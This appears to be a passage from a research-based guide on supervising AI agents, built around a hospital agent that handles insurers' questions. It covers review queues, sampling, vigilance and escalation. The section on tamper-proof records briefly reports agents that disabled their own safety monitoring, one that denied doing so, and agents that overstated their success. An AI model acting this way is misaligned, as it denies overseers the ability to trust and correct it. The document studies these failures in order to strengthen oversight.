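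Stopping an agent can cause problems. If the agent has withdrawn an incomplete MRI request but hasn't submitted the new one, a pause leaves the patient with no request. The software should therefore show the supervisor what is unfinished. Correcting an agent while it runs doesn't always work either. A developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study found that an agent didn't recover after a correction, and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. At the hospital, a restarted agent would need a record of what it had already sent, or it might send the insurer everything twice.

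The hospital can delay some irreversible actions to leave time to stop them. If the mail system holds each answer to an insurer for an hour, a supervisor who receives an alert during that hour can cancel it. Most insurers' questions can wait that long, but the delay doesn't help with mistakes that people find only the next morning.

### How users supervise coding agents

Much of the evidence on how people supervise agents in practice comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as a search or a file edit) that customers' agents made through its public interface for software developers. These calls cover many kinds of work, but Anthropic could study each one only in isolation. It could follow whole sessions in its own product, Claude Code, and sampled 500,000 of them.

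New users of Claude Code let it run with full auto-approval, approving no actions individually, in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic thinks people change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. In its view, beginners rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

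This is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught an error. In 32% of interruptions the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code's default settings steer beginners towards approving each action. The study doesn't measure how many of the agent's mistakes either group missed.

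People were involved in some way in 87% of the tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of those for complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's main explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. So people were least involved in the work where an early error can affect the most later steps.

Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared irreversible, but the share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be much higher, because one task can take many tool calls. For example, if an agent looks things up 124 times in each task and then sends a letter it can't recall, only 0.8% of its tool calls are irreversible, even though every task ends with an irreversible action.

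Claude Code also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. It did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to gather test results and other diagnostic information (21%), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%), obtain missing access (12%) or get confirmation before acting (11%). Anthropic considers such stops an important kind of oversight, but cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments. The stops can't replace review, because an agent that hasn't detected that a scan is out of date won't ask about it.

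The study covers only one company's models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls and almost all of the Claude Code sessions, and code is unusually easy to test before anyone relies on it. Claude assigned the labels for complexity, human involvement and reversibility. Anthropic checked some of them by hand and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so it treats the involvement figures as upper bounds. But it couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later in their own systems.

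### Later data

Independent data only partly agree with the study. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns and users interrupted in 4.5%, so people stopped the agent more often than it stopped itself. The two studies covered different developers and may have counted different kinds of stops. It seems unsafe to assume that an agent will ask more often than its supervisor needs to intervene.

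Developers objected far more often after the agent had finished. They corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. This share was about the same whether the agent wrote nearly all the code or the developer wrote some of it too. Yet code that agents wrote almost alone introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for shared code. The projects may have differed in other ways, but the comparison is a reason not to judge supervision by how often people object.

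*AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis by Jellyfish Research, a company that sells software for measuring engineering work, found that the median Claude Code session lasted one minute, while the longest 0.1% ran for 94 minutes or more. In 83% of the longest turns, a person was active for at most 30% of the time. That figure partly reflects how Jellyfish defines a turn, which is the stretch between two human inputs.

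Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, by August 2026, users approved 97% of permission prompts and started a quarter of interactive sessions with the prompts switched off. They reviewed plans more closely, rejecting 39%. Anthropic has since replaced most prompts with an automated check, but the prompts return if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

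### How many cases one reviewer can check

A reviewer who needs an average of *s* minutes per case can check at most 60/*s* cases an hour, so two minutes per case allows 30. The average must be the mean rather than the median, because a few slow cases take up a lot of the day. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), experts took a median of 36 seconds over each woman's mammograms but a mean of 69. An expert could therefore check about 52 cases an hour, not the 100 calculated from the median.

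A reviewer also can't work at full capacity without a long queue. Suppose cases arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour, and the reviewer can check an average of μ per hour, with some cases taking much longer than others. In the standard model of such a queue, which assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is

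**1 / (μ − λ) hours.**

For a reviewer who can check 30 cases an hour, this gives:

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average number of cases waiting or under review | Average time until a case is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 1 | 4 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 4 | 10 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 9 | 20 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 29 | 1 hour |

These are long-run averages. Going from 27 to 29 arrivals an hour triples the delay, because the reviewer can't use idle minutes to get ahead on cases that haven't arrived yet. At 30 arrivals an hour or more, the queue has no stable average length. At 36 an hour, it grows by an average of six cases every hour and reaches about 48 by the end of an eight-hour day. Real review times may vary less than the model assumes, which would shorten the delays, but the delays would still rise steeply as arrivals approached 30 an hour. The hospital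 would do better to plan for 24 cases an hour than for 30.

A busy reviewer may read faster, so the queue stays short while the reviews get worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this oversight saturation and warns that it can exist unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the risk. In its experiment with a coding agent, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of the extra time went on repairing the defect, so slower work alone wouldn't close the gap in detection. Still, the hospital should track the minutes spent on each review as well as the length of the queue.

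### How many agents one person can supervise

There is no well-tested figure for how many AI agents one person can supervise. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) says only that detailed supervision may be feasible for one agent but is not for hundreds, so the supervisor has to choose which agents to examine.

The number of agents one person can supervise depends mainly on how many cases each agent sends for review. If each agent sends three cases an hour, a person who can review 24 an hour can supervise eight agents. If better rules reduce that to one case an hour, the same person could in theory supervise 24. Agents with similar accuracy can still need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target,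 one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. For 1,000 cases at two minutes each, that is about 13 hours of review for the first system and 10 for the second.

The real limit is lower than this arithmetic suggests, for two reasons. First, switching between agents takes effort because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, an overseer has to keep track of an agent's goal, its current state and what it has already done. Eight agents answering insurers' questions are easier to follow than eight doing different jobs. Second, the queue formula assumes that cases arrive independently, but several agents can need help at the same time. If all eight use the same insurer's website and its layout changes overnight, the supervisor may receive eight sets of alerts at once.

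Many organisations avoid the problem by letting agents take only a few steps on their own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### What a sample can find

If the hospital can't afford to check every answer, it can check a random sample. With a 10% sample, each bad answer has a 90% chance of escaping, so the chance of seeing at least one of *k* bad answers is

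**1 − 0.9^*k*.**

A reviewer may see a bad answer without recognising it. If the reviewer detects 60% of the errors in the sample, each bad answer has a 6% chance of being found, and the formula becomes 1 − 0.94^*k*.

| Bad answers (*k*) | Chance that at least one is in the sample | Chance that the reviewer finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6% |
| 7 | 52% | 35% |
| 22 | 90% | 74% |

A random sample is therefore a poor way to catch a single serious mistake. If 2% of the month's 1,000 answers are wrong, the sample will contain an average of two of those 20 errors, and the reviewer will find about one. The sample is useful mainly for estimating the error rate and revealing faults that the agent repeats. Even a repeated mistake will occur an average of ten times before one instance lands in the sample, and about 17 times before the reviewer finds one. Software should choose the sample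 after the agent has finished, so that neither the agent nor the staff can treat those cases differently.

Sampling by risk is better when some errors would do much more harm than others, or when staff can predict where errors are likely. Suppose eight of the 1,000 answers include psychiatric notes. A 10% random sample has a 43% chance of including none of them, whereas checking all eight takes about 16 minutes.

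The same holds for likely errors, as with the clinic's riskiest submissions. If 200 unusual answers, such as those with very long attachments, contain 16 of the 20 errors, a reviewer who checks 100 of them would see eight errors on average, compared with two in a random sample of the same size. But then nobody would look at the other 800 answers, and the hospital wouldn't find out if its idea of what is risky was wrong or out of date.

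A reasonable compromise is to draw 80 checks from the unusual group and 20 from the rest, which would still find between six and seven errors on average. If the error rate among the ordinary answers then rose from 0.5% to 5%, the 20 checks would have a 64% chance of including an error each month. To get the overall error rate, the hospital also has to calculate each group's rate separately and weight the two by group size. Otherwise the 8% rate in the unusual group would make the agent's error rate look four times as high as it is.

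### Rare errors and fading attention

All these calculations treat the reviewer's detection rate as fixed, but attention can fade when errors are rare. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues trace the idea to the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on duty, a decline psychologists call a vigilance decrement. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians who review AI output could become less vigilant in the same way if the AI is rarely wrong.

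Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich (2021), in *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, separated the effect of rare targets from ordinary tiredness. Participants watched moving dots on a screen and had to press a button when one left its path and threatened to hit an object in the centre. They did this for about half an hour with frequent targets, when half of the relevant dots needed a response, and for about as long with rare ones, when only 6% did. The share of targets they missed fell from 29% to about 17% when targets were frequent, but rose from 40% to as much as 76% by the last block when they were rare. Each block in the rare condition had only two targets, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the miss rates clearly moved in opposite directions.

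Rare targets are hard to find even in a short session. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of searches. An earlier group of researchers tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback on the answers helped, but they also increased false alarms. For the hospital, this suggests grouping planted errors into short practice sessions in which staff learn immediately what they missed.

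The evidence from real work is more encouraging. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed mammograms from 1,069,566 women, read by 360 experts in the English breast screening programme. Screening found cancer in fewer than 1% of the women, yet the experts detected as many cancers late in a session of up to 200 cases as at the start, and they worked faster. They also called back fewer women for further tests late in a session (3.24% compared with 4.66% at the start), mostly by avoiding false alarms.

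Unlike the people watching dots, the experts were highly trained, chose their own pace and breaks, and were doing work in which a missed cancer would harm a real patient. They also had to make a decision about every case, which someone watching a scrolling log doesn't. The hospital could likewise give reviewers a batch of separate cases, have them record a decision for each, and let them choose when to stop. This might help less with agents, because no clerk has spent years finding agents' mistakes, as radiologists have with cancers. The study also shows only that detection didn't decline during a session. The experts may still have missed cancers, since a further 2,046 women learned that they had cancer after developing symptoms within three years, though some of those tumours may not have been visible at screening.

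Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment is closer to supervising an agent. Thirty-six people with at least basic programming skills each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning one that passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, but they caught only 28 of the 71 defects. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they are would reveal little.

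A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group included only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Skill at the underlying work mattered more than familiarity with agents. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while people who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did. A hospital should therefore choose reviewers who know insurers' requirements well, even if they have never used an agent.

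Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and training them to recognise fatigue. Another option is to have a second AI model do the repetitive checking. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary permission prompts. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of such commands, regardless of session length. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user.

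Of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check allowed, the testers refused only six, so requiring their approval for every command as well would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. As with two human reviewers, people would add more by checking something the automated check does not, such as whether the agent was doing the right task.

### Records that the agent can't change

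A supervisor who reads only the agent's account of its work may not learn what the agent did or why. Some developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, and one estimated that agents were wrong about their own reasons 10% of the time while sounding very confident. Mitchell and colleagues note that an agent's written reasoning may not be what drove its actions. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one had falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

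Such behaviour seems to be uncommon but not negligible. Baumann and colleagues report that another team, at Transluce, examined the SWE-chat sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of them and exaggerated claims of success in 1.8%. The team could check the sessions because a separate program had recorded each one, including the agent's tool calls, and linked it to the code the developer saved.

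The hospital needs similar records from the systems the agent uses. The patient record system can log every chart the agent opens, and the mail system can keep an exact copy of every document it sends. The insurer's website shows what arrived. The agent should have its own login, so that nobody confuses its actions with a clerk's, and that login should not be able to edit the logs or switch them off. Logging software can also make tampering visible by adding to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, the codes no longer match.

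Comparing the records is often more useful than reading any one of them. Suppose the agent reports sending 40 answers on Monday, but the mail system has copies of 41 and the insurers' websites show only 38. The agent left one answer out of its report, and three never arrived. Software can check every answer this way each night, so a clerk has four cases to look into instead of 41.

A log of actions can't show what the agent failed to do, such as answering a question it overlooked. So the hospital should also take a list of open questions directly from the insurers' websites and alert a clerk to any left unanswered for two days.

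## Handling exceptions and keeping the skill to do so

The hospital's agent won't be able to answer some of the insurer's questions. It can send a report the insurer asks for, but if the insurer wants to know why an ultrasound wouldn't be enough, the answer depends on the cardiologist's judgement. The agent should escalate such an exception, which means handing it to a person. This helps the patient only if the agent recognises the exception in time and the person still knows how to do the work.

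### When the agent hands over

Fixed rules are the easiest triggers to write and test, but they cover only the situations that somebody foresaw. Under the rules in *Generative AI Needs a Pilot*, nurses who sort patients' requests with AI support pass a case to a physician if it falls outside the protocol, contains any warning sign, or comes from a patient who has made contact repeatedly. An agent could follow the same rules. The repeated-contact rule is especially useful because it needs no medical judgement and catches patients whom earlier answers didn't help.

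An agent should also hand over to a person when a step fails. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists lack of progress as a condition for escalation, so an agent that can't log in to the insurer's website would stop after a few attempts. Under the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed set of rules for how people and agents share work, the agent also records the type of reason for the handover, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or lack of authority. The hospital can count the handovers of each type. If most are due to insufficient evidence, the agent may need access to another records system.

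A confidence threshold covers cases where no rule applies and nothing has visibly failed. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the best threshold from two costs. Let *q* be the chance that the agent is right, *L* the loss if it acts and is wrong, and *a* the cost of asking a person. Acting costs an average of (1 − *q*) × *L*, so the agent should escalate when

***q* < 1 − *a* / *L*.**

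If a wrong answer costs the hospital $100 and a clerk's time costs $10, the agent should escalate whenever it is less than 90% sure. This threshold is correct only if the clerk is always right. If the clerk is right 95% of the time, the clerk's errors add an average of $5 to the cost of each escalation, and the threshold falls to 85%.

The agent's confidence also has to match its accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight AI models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then either act on the prediction or escalate. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when its accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano escalated half the time when its accuracy was 91%. Across all the models and conditions, 66% of the comparisons showed overconfidence. Telling one small model that an error cost four times as much as an escalation barely changed its choices,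 unless the model also reasoned at length before answering. Newer models may do better, but a hospital should test its own agent on cases with known answers before relying on a threshold of 90%.

Finally, the patient or customer can ask for a person. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Call Center Operations in a High-Volume Neurology Practice* (Espinosa, Espinosa and Espinosa, 2026) describes a Florida practice where an AI system answers every call. The system passes on possible emergencies, medication problems and insurance appeals, and callers can reach a human at any point by asking.

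Many people won't ask for a person, and software is bad at detecting that they want one. Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Voice Matter?*, studied follow-up calls that an AI voice agent made to eye patients. About 59% of the patients' replies were one or two words long. In two calls, patients gave the same answer, "Some of the time", but listeners judged only one of them to be frustrated. Thirty calls contained 39 frustrated one-word replies, and each of the five AI models tested detected only three or four of them from the transcript. One model detected 23 when given the audio and told to attend to how the patient spoke, though audio made some other models less accurate overall. The researchers had picked calls likely to contain frustration, so these figures don't show how common it is, but they are a good reason to offer a person early in the call.

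### Needless and missed escalations

An agent can escalate a case it could have finished or fail to escalate one that needed a person. Making it more cautious reduces missed escalations but adds needless ones. The table uses a hypothetical 1,000 cases, of which 100 need a person.

| Setting | Cases escalated | Needless | Missed | Cost if a missed case costs $100 | Cost if a missed case costs $200 |
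|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 365 | 270 | 5 | $3,200 | $3,700 |
| Moderate | 175 | 90 | 15 | $2,400 | $3,900 |
| Confident | 78 | 18 | 40 | $4,180 | $8,180 |

Each needless escalation costs $10 in staff time. The moderate setting is cheapest if a missed case costs $100, and the cautious setting is cheapest if it costs $200. The two settings cost the same if a missed case costs $180. But at the cautious setting, about three in four escalations are needless, and staff who see so many may start to skim them.

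Developers often report these errors as precision (higher with fewer needless escalations) and recall (higher with fewer missed ones). *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports more than 90% on both for an agent that questions customers and routes them to the right team. If 100 customers needed a person, such an agent would miss fewer than ten and needlessly escalate at most about ten others. But precision depends on how many customers need a person, so in a service where few do, most of the same agent's escalations could be needless.

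Missed escalations look like any other finished case, so they are much harder to count than needless ones, which a clerk can mark. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) has this problem on its phone line. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), from the SSA Office of the Inspector General, reports that automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in the 2025 fiscal year, up from about 300,000 the year before. In a survey after the call, 87% of respondents said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact, but callers who dealt only with the automated system couldn't take the survey. The agency also reviews transcripts and collects comments on its website, and KFF Health News found complaints about the phone bot on its Facebook page, but none of these sources gives a rate of missed escalations.

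The neurology practice's figures have a similar gap. Espinosa and colleagues report that the AI system answers all of the practice's 400 to 500 daily calls, but they count only 5,484 communications in 86 days, or about 64 a day, and don't explain the difference. They estimate that 35% to 50% of calls would need a person even if the system had full access to the practice's records, based on reviewers' judgement rather than a measured escalation rate. The practice identified no missed emergencies, and Espinosa and colleagues call for larger studies with formal safety measures.

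*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends checking whether a system identifies the cases that need a person. A random sample of 100 finished cases would include only about two of the 15 missed escalations at the moderate setting, so the hospital should also review cases where the patient or insurer came back about the same matter within a week, which are more likely to be missed escalations.

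### What a good handover contains

A person who receives an exception needs to know enough to continue without repeating the agent's work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists the original goal word for word, what the agent finished, what it tried without success, why it stopped, and its suggestion for what to do next. It also wants the software to save the agent's place, so that the agent can continue after the person has helped. The list leaves out the deadline, which is often the first thing a clerk needs. For the insurer's question about the ultrasound, a handover might look like this:

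| Part | What the clerk sees |
|---|---|
| Time to act | The insurer closes the request on Thursday at 5 p.m.; the cardiologist is in clinic until Wednesday noon |
| Reason for handover | The insurer asks why an ultrasound isn't enough, and the agent may not answer clinical questions |
| Known | The patient had an ultrasound at another hospital in March |
| Uncertain | The report calls the images "limited", but doesn't say whether they were good enough to rule out a problem |
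| Tried | The agent asked the other hospital for the images on Monday and has had no reply |
| Already sent | The request form, the cardiologist's note and last week's test results; nothing yet in answer to this question |
| Suggestion | Ask the cardiologist for two sentences on what the MRI would add |

The "already sent" line helps the clerk avoid sending the insurer something twice or contradicting an earlier answer. It should come from the mail system's copies, not from the agent's report. The suggestion comes last so that the clerk reads the facts before the agent's opinion of them.

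An agent with a small doubt can ask a person a question instead of handing over the whole task. In an example from *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a customer has two active orders and mentions cancelling only one. The agent asks a staff member to choose from a few fixed options. If nobody replies in time, it uses a default answer, which could be to leave both orders alone until the customer confirms.

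The same protocol covers the end of a shift, when one person hands their open cases to another. The software reassigns the cases only once the new person accepts them, so a case is less likely to go unattended because each person thinks the other has it. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) recommends telling the patient or customer that a person is taking over from the agent and why, and never making them repeat what they have already told the agent.

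### Taking over in mid-chat at Alibaba

Some of the best evidence on how well people take over from AI agents comes from customer service. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on Taobao, the main shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba, over 17 days in August 2024. An agent handled standardised questions for 302 workers, who supervised it, took over when necessary and handled all other chats themselves. Another 345 workers handled every chat without the agent.

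People took over 65% of the 11,069 chats that the agent started. The table compares these chats with similar ones that workers handled alone.

| What happened | Share of chats | Length of chat | Customers returning with the same issue within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software escalated a problem the agent couldn't solve | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
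| Software escalated because the customer was frustrated or doubtful | 8.6% | 50% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |
| The worker stepped in first | 12.3% | 10% longer | 3 points fewer (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

(Wang and colleagues treat their logarithmic estimates of length as percentages, which gives 64.6% for the last row. The table converts them.)

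When the agent met a problem it couldn't solve, workers rescued the chat but took about a fifth more time. They did much worse with frustrated customers. The software tended to detect frustration late in the chat, and workers then sent fewer messages (8.9 on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation) and took less initiative to find a solution. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort because they thought it was too late to save the chat.

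This explanation is plausible, but a difference of one message seems too small to account for most of the drop in ratings. The comparison is also unfair to the workers. The researchers matched chats on 12 characteristics of the customer, worker and issue, but the workers' own chats didn't have to contain a frustrated customer. Some of the drop probably reflects how hard the frustrated customers were to please. Pay could also have contributed, since workers apparently earned a quality bonus only on chats that the agent wasn't eligible to handle.

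Workers who stepped in on their own initiative did so earlier, and the rating fell less. They chose which chats to enter, so this doesn't prove that earlier takeover would help every customer. The result is still a good reason to give supervisors an easy way to step in and to set the software to escalate at the first sign of trouble, such as a customer asking the same question twice.

Ratings for the chats that nobody took over fell almost as much as those from frustrated customers, so a low escalation rate isn't reliable evidence of success. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent's communication style, because customers were no more likely to return with the same issue. The agent may also have failed to escalate some of these chats when it should have. Today's agents would probably need help with fewer than 65% of such chats, but a lower rate could equally come from an agent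 that doesn't notice when customers are unhappy.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, but they leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which are often the hardest. The operator must also take over when the automation fails, and by then something unusual is already happening. The job therefore requires more skill than before, but the automation has removed the daily practice that built that skill.

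Bainbridge distinguished an operator's loss of long-term skill, which fades without use, from the loss of a current picture of the process. Operators who controlled a plant by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone responding to an alarm has no such time, and a clerk who receives an escalation is in much the same position. A good handover can restore some of that picture but not the skill.

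The first people to supervise an automated system, such as an AI agent, used to do the work by hand. Their skills can make the system appear safe, but their successors will never acquire those skills. The most reliable of these systems may also need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely intervene.

The Alibaba experiment fits only part of this argument. The agent handled standardised questions and left the rest to people, as Bainbridge would have expected. But on the remaining chats, workers with an agent finished slightly faster and earned ratings 0.09 points higher than workers without one. They also switched between chats less often, so the agent seems to have freed some of their attention. Only about 6% of all chats were suitable for the agent, and the experiment lasted 17 days, so workers kept nearly all their ordinary practice. The study therefore couldn't show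 what happens when people lose that practice.

### What happens to the case mix

The hardest cases also take the most time, so the share of cases automated overstates the time saved. Suppose a clerk handles 100 cases, of which 70 are easy and take 2 minutes each, and 30 are hard and take 8. The total is 140 + 240 = 380 minutes. If an agent handles the easy cases, the clerk still has 240 minutes of work, so automating 70% of the cases saves only 37% of the time.

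| What the clerk does | Minutes | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 cases | 380 | – |
| The 30 hard cases | 240 | 37% |
| The 30 hard cases, each 21% longer because the clerk takes over from the agent | 290 | 24% |
| The 30 hard cases, plus a one-minute check of each easy one | 310 | 18% |
| The longer hard cases and the checks | 360 | 5% |

The 21% figure comes from Alibaba's technical escalations and may not apply to a hospital. But it shows how the agent could finish most cases and still save the clerk almost no time.

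Reports from patient call lines call for the same caution. The health reporter Jill Hughes (2026) writes in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that a pilot in North Carolina cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. The nurses' workload may have fallen by much less if the agent took mostly short calls, or if some of its callers later reached a nurse.

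The clerk's average case now takes 8 minutes instead of 3.8. A manager who still expects the old average will think the clerk has slowed down. If the hospital fills the saved time with more exceptions, the clerk will handle about 47 hard cases in the time that 30 hard and 70 easy ones used to take. That could be exhausting, since the easy cases served as breaks. New clerks also learned the job by handling the easy cases.

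### Evidence on loss of skill

The best-known evidence that AI can erode medical skill is a 2025 colonoscopy study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced Polish doctors who had begun using AI that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. They compared colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI before and after they started using it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the patients in both periods were alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about six more patients per hundred.

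But Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, classifies the finding as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect, because comparing two periods can't separate the effect of AI from other changes. For example, in the second period the doctors might have been busier, or their patients might have had fewer adenomas.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

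| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had AI. Once they stopped using it, neither group was significantly better or worse than before they had it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish study measured unaided skill while the doctors were still using AI in other examinations, whereas theirs measured it after the doctors had stopped using AI. Both results could be right if people recover the lost skill once they work without AI again.

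The Norwegian result is less reassuring than it first appears. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors is wide enough to allow a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. AI also made no clear difference to these doctors' results while they had it, so they may never have relied on it, in which case they were unlikely to lose skill because of it.

Other studies are mildly encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study in which detection without AI didn't decline after AI was introduced, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. But the experience doctors gained over those three years could have hidden some loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on quality measures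 than those who trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could explain the result.

These doctors still performed the whole examination themselves, with AI only highlighting areas on the screen. An agent that carries out the work itself removes much more practice. A clerk whose agent prepares every routine request may go months without writing one. The loss of skill could therefore be greater than in colonoscopy, but it could also matter less, because a clerk can look up an insurer's rule, while a doctor can't go back for a polyp they never saw.

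### Keeping the skill

Regular unaided work is the most direct remedy, and Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. If the clerk keeps 10 of the 70 easy cases, the time saved falls only from 37% to 32%. However, the Polish doctors were still doing some examinations without AI when their detection fell, so a little unaided work may not be enough. The clerk should also do these cases from beginning to end, because correcting the agent's draft gives little practice in deciding what belongs in it.

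Simulation suits events that are too rare or dangerous to practise on real cases. The hospital could rehearse a day when the agent is down or has sent records to the wrong insurer. Staff can make mistakes without harming anyone and learn the right answer immediately. Bainbridge objected that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't imagined, so training should teach general ways to diagnose problems as well as responses to known failures.

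Rotation moves people between supervising the agent and doing the ordinary work. Alibaba's workers did both at once, and Wang and colleagues think this preserves their knowledge of customers' problems. Full-time supervisors might notice frustration sooner, but they would spend their days with customers the agent had already annoyed, and might slowly forget how to do the rest of the job. The experiment had no full-time supervisors, so this comparison is a prediction. Rotation fails if the agent has taken over so much that little ordinary work is left.

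These remedies for AI agents are hard to rank without trials that compare them. For the hospital, the best starting point seems to be a mixed role in which the clerk handles some complete cases without AI each week, plus simulations a few times a year for failures that ordinary work doesn't cover. Sánchez recommends measuring how clinicians perform with and without AI. The clerk's unaided cases could provide that measurement if a colleague checks them and the hospital compares the error rate from one quarter to the next.

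## Deciding who answers for the outcome

Even a skilled clerk and a careful cardiologist will miss some of the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent attaches last year's heart scan to the MRI request, the insurer refuses the request, and the patient's heart disease gets worse in the weeks before anyone corrects the mistake. Nobody can sue the agent or take away its licence. The hospital has delegated the action, but a person who may never have seen the file usually remains responsible.

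Responsibility for the outcome may also fall on nobody. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), a paper on agents in healthcare, found no shared understanding of what "agentic AI" is, which lets developers, hospitals and regulators each place responsibility elsewhere. It also found that systems sold as agentic have sharply limited autonomy in practice. A vendor could therefore advertise an agent as working alone and, after an accident, call it a tool that a doctor was using.

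### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, named the first of these problems in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over what it did. This protects the technology's reputation. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which much of the blame fell on the operators and pilots rather than on the design of the systems.

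An operator who ignores a clear warning had control and deserves some blame. To judge whether an operator had control, we can ask what they could see, how much time they had, and whether they could have stopped the action.

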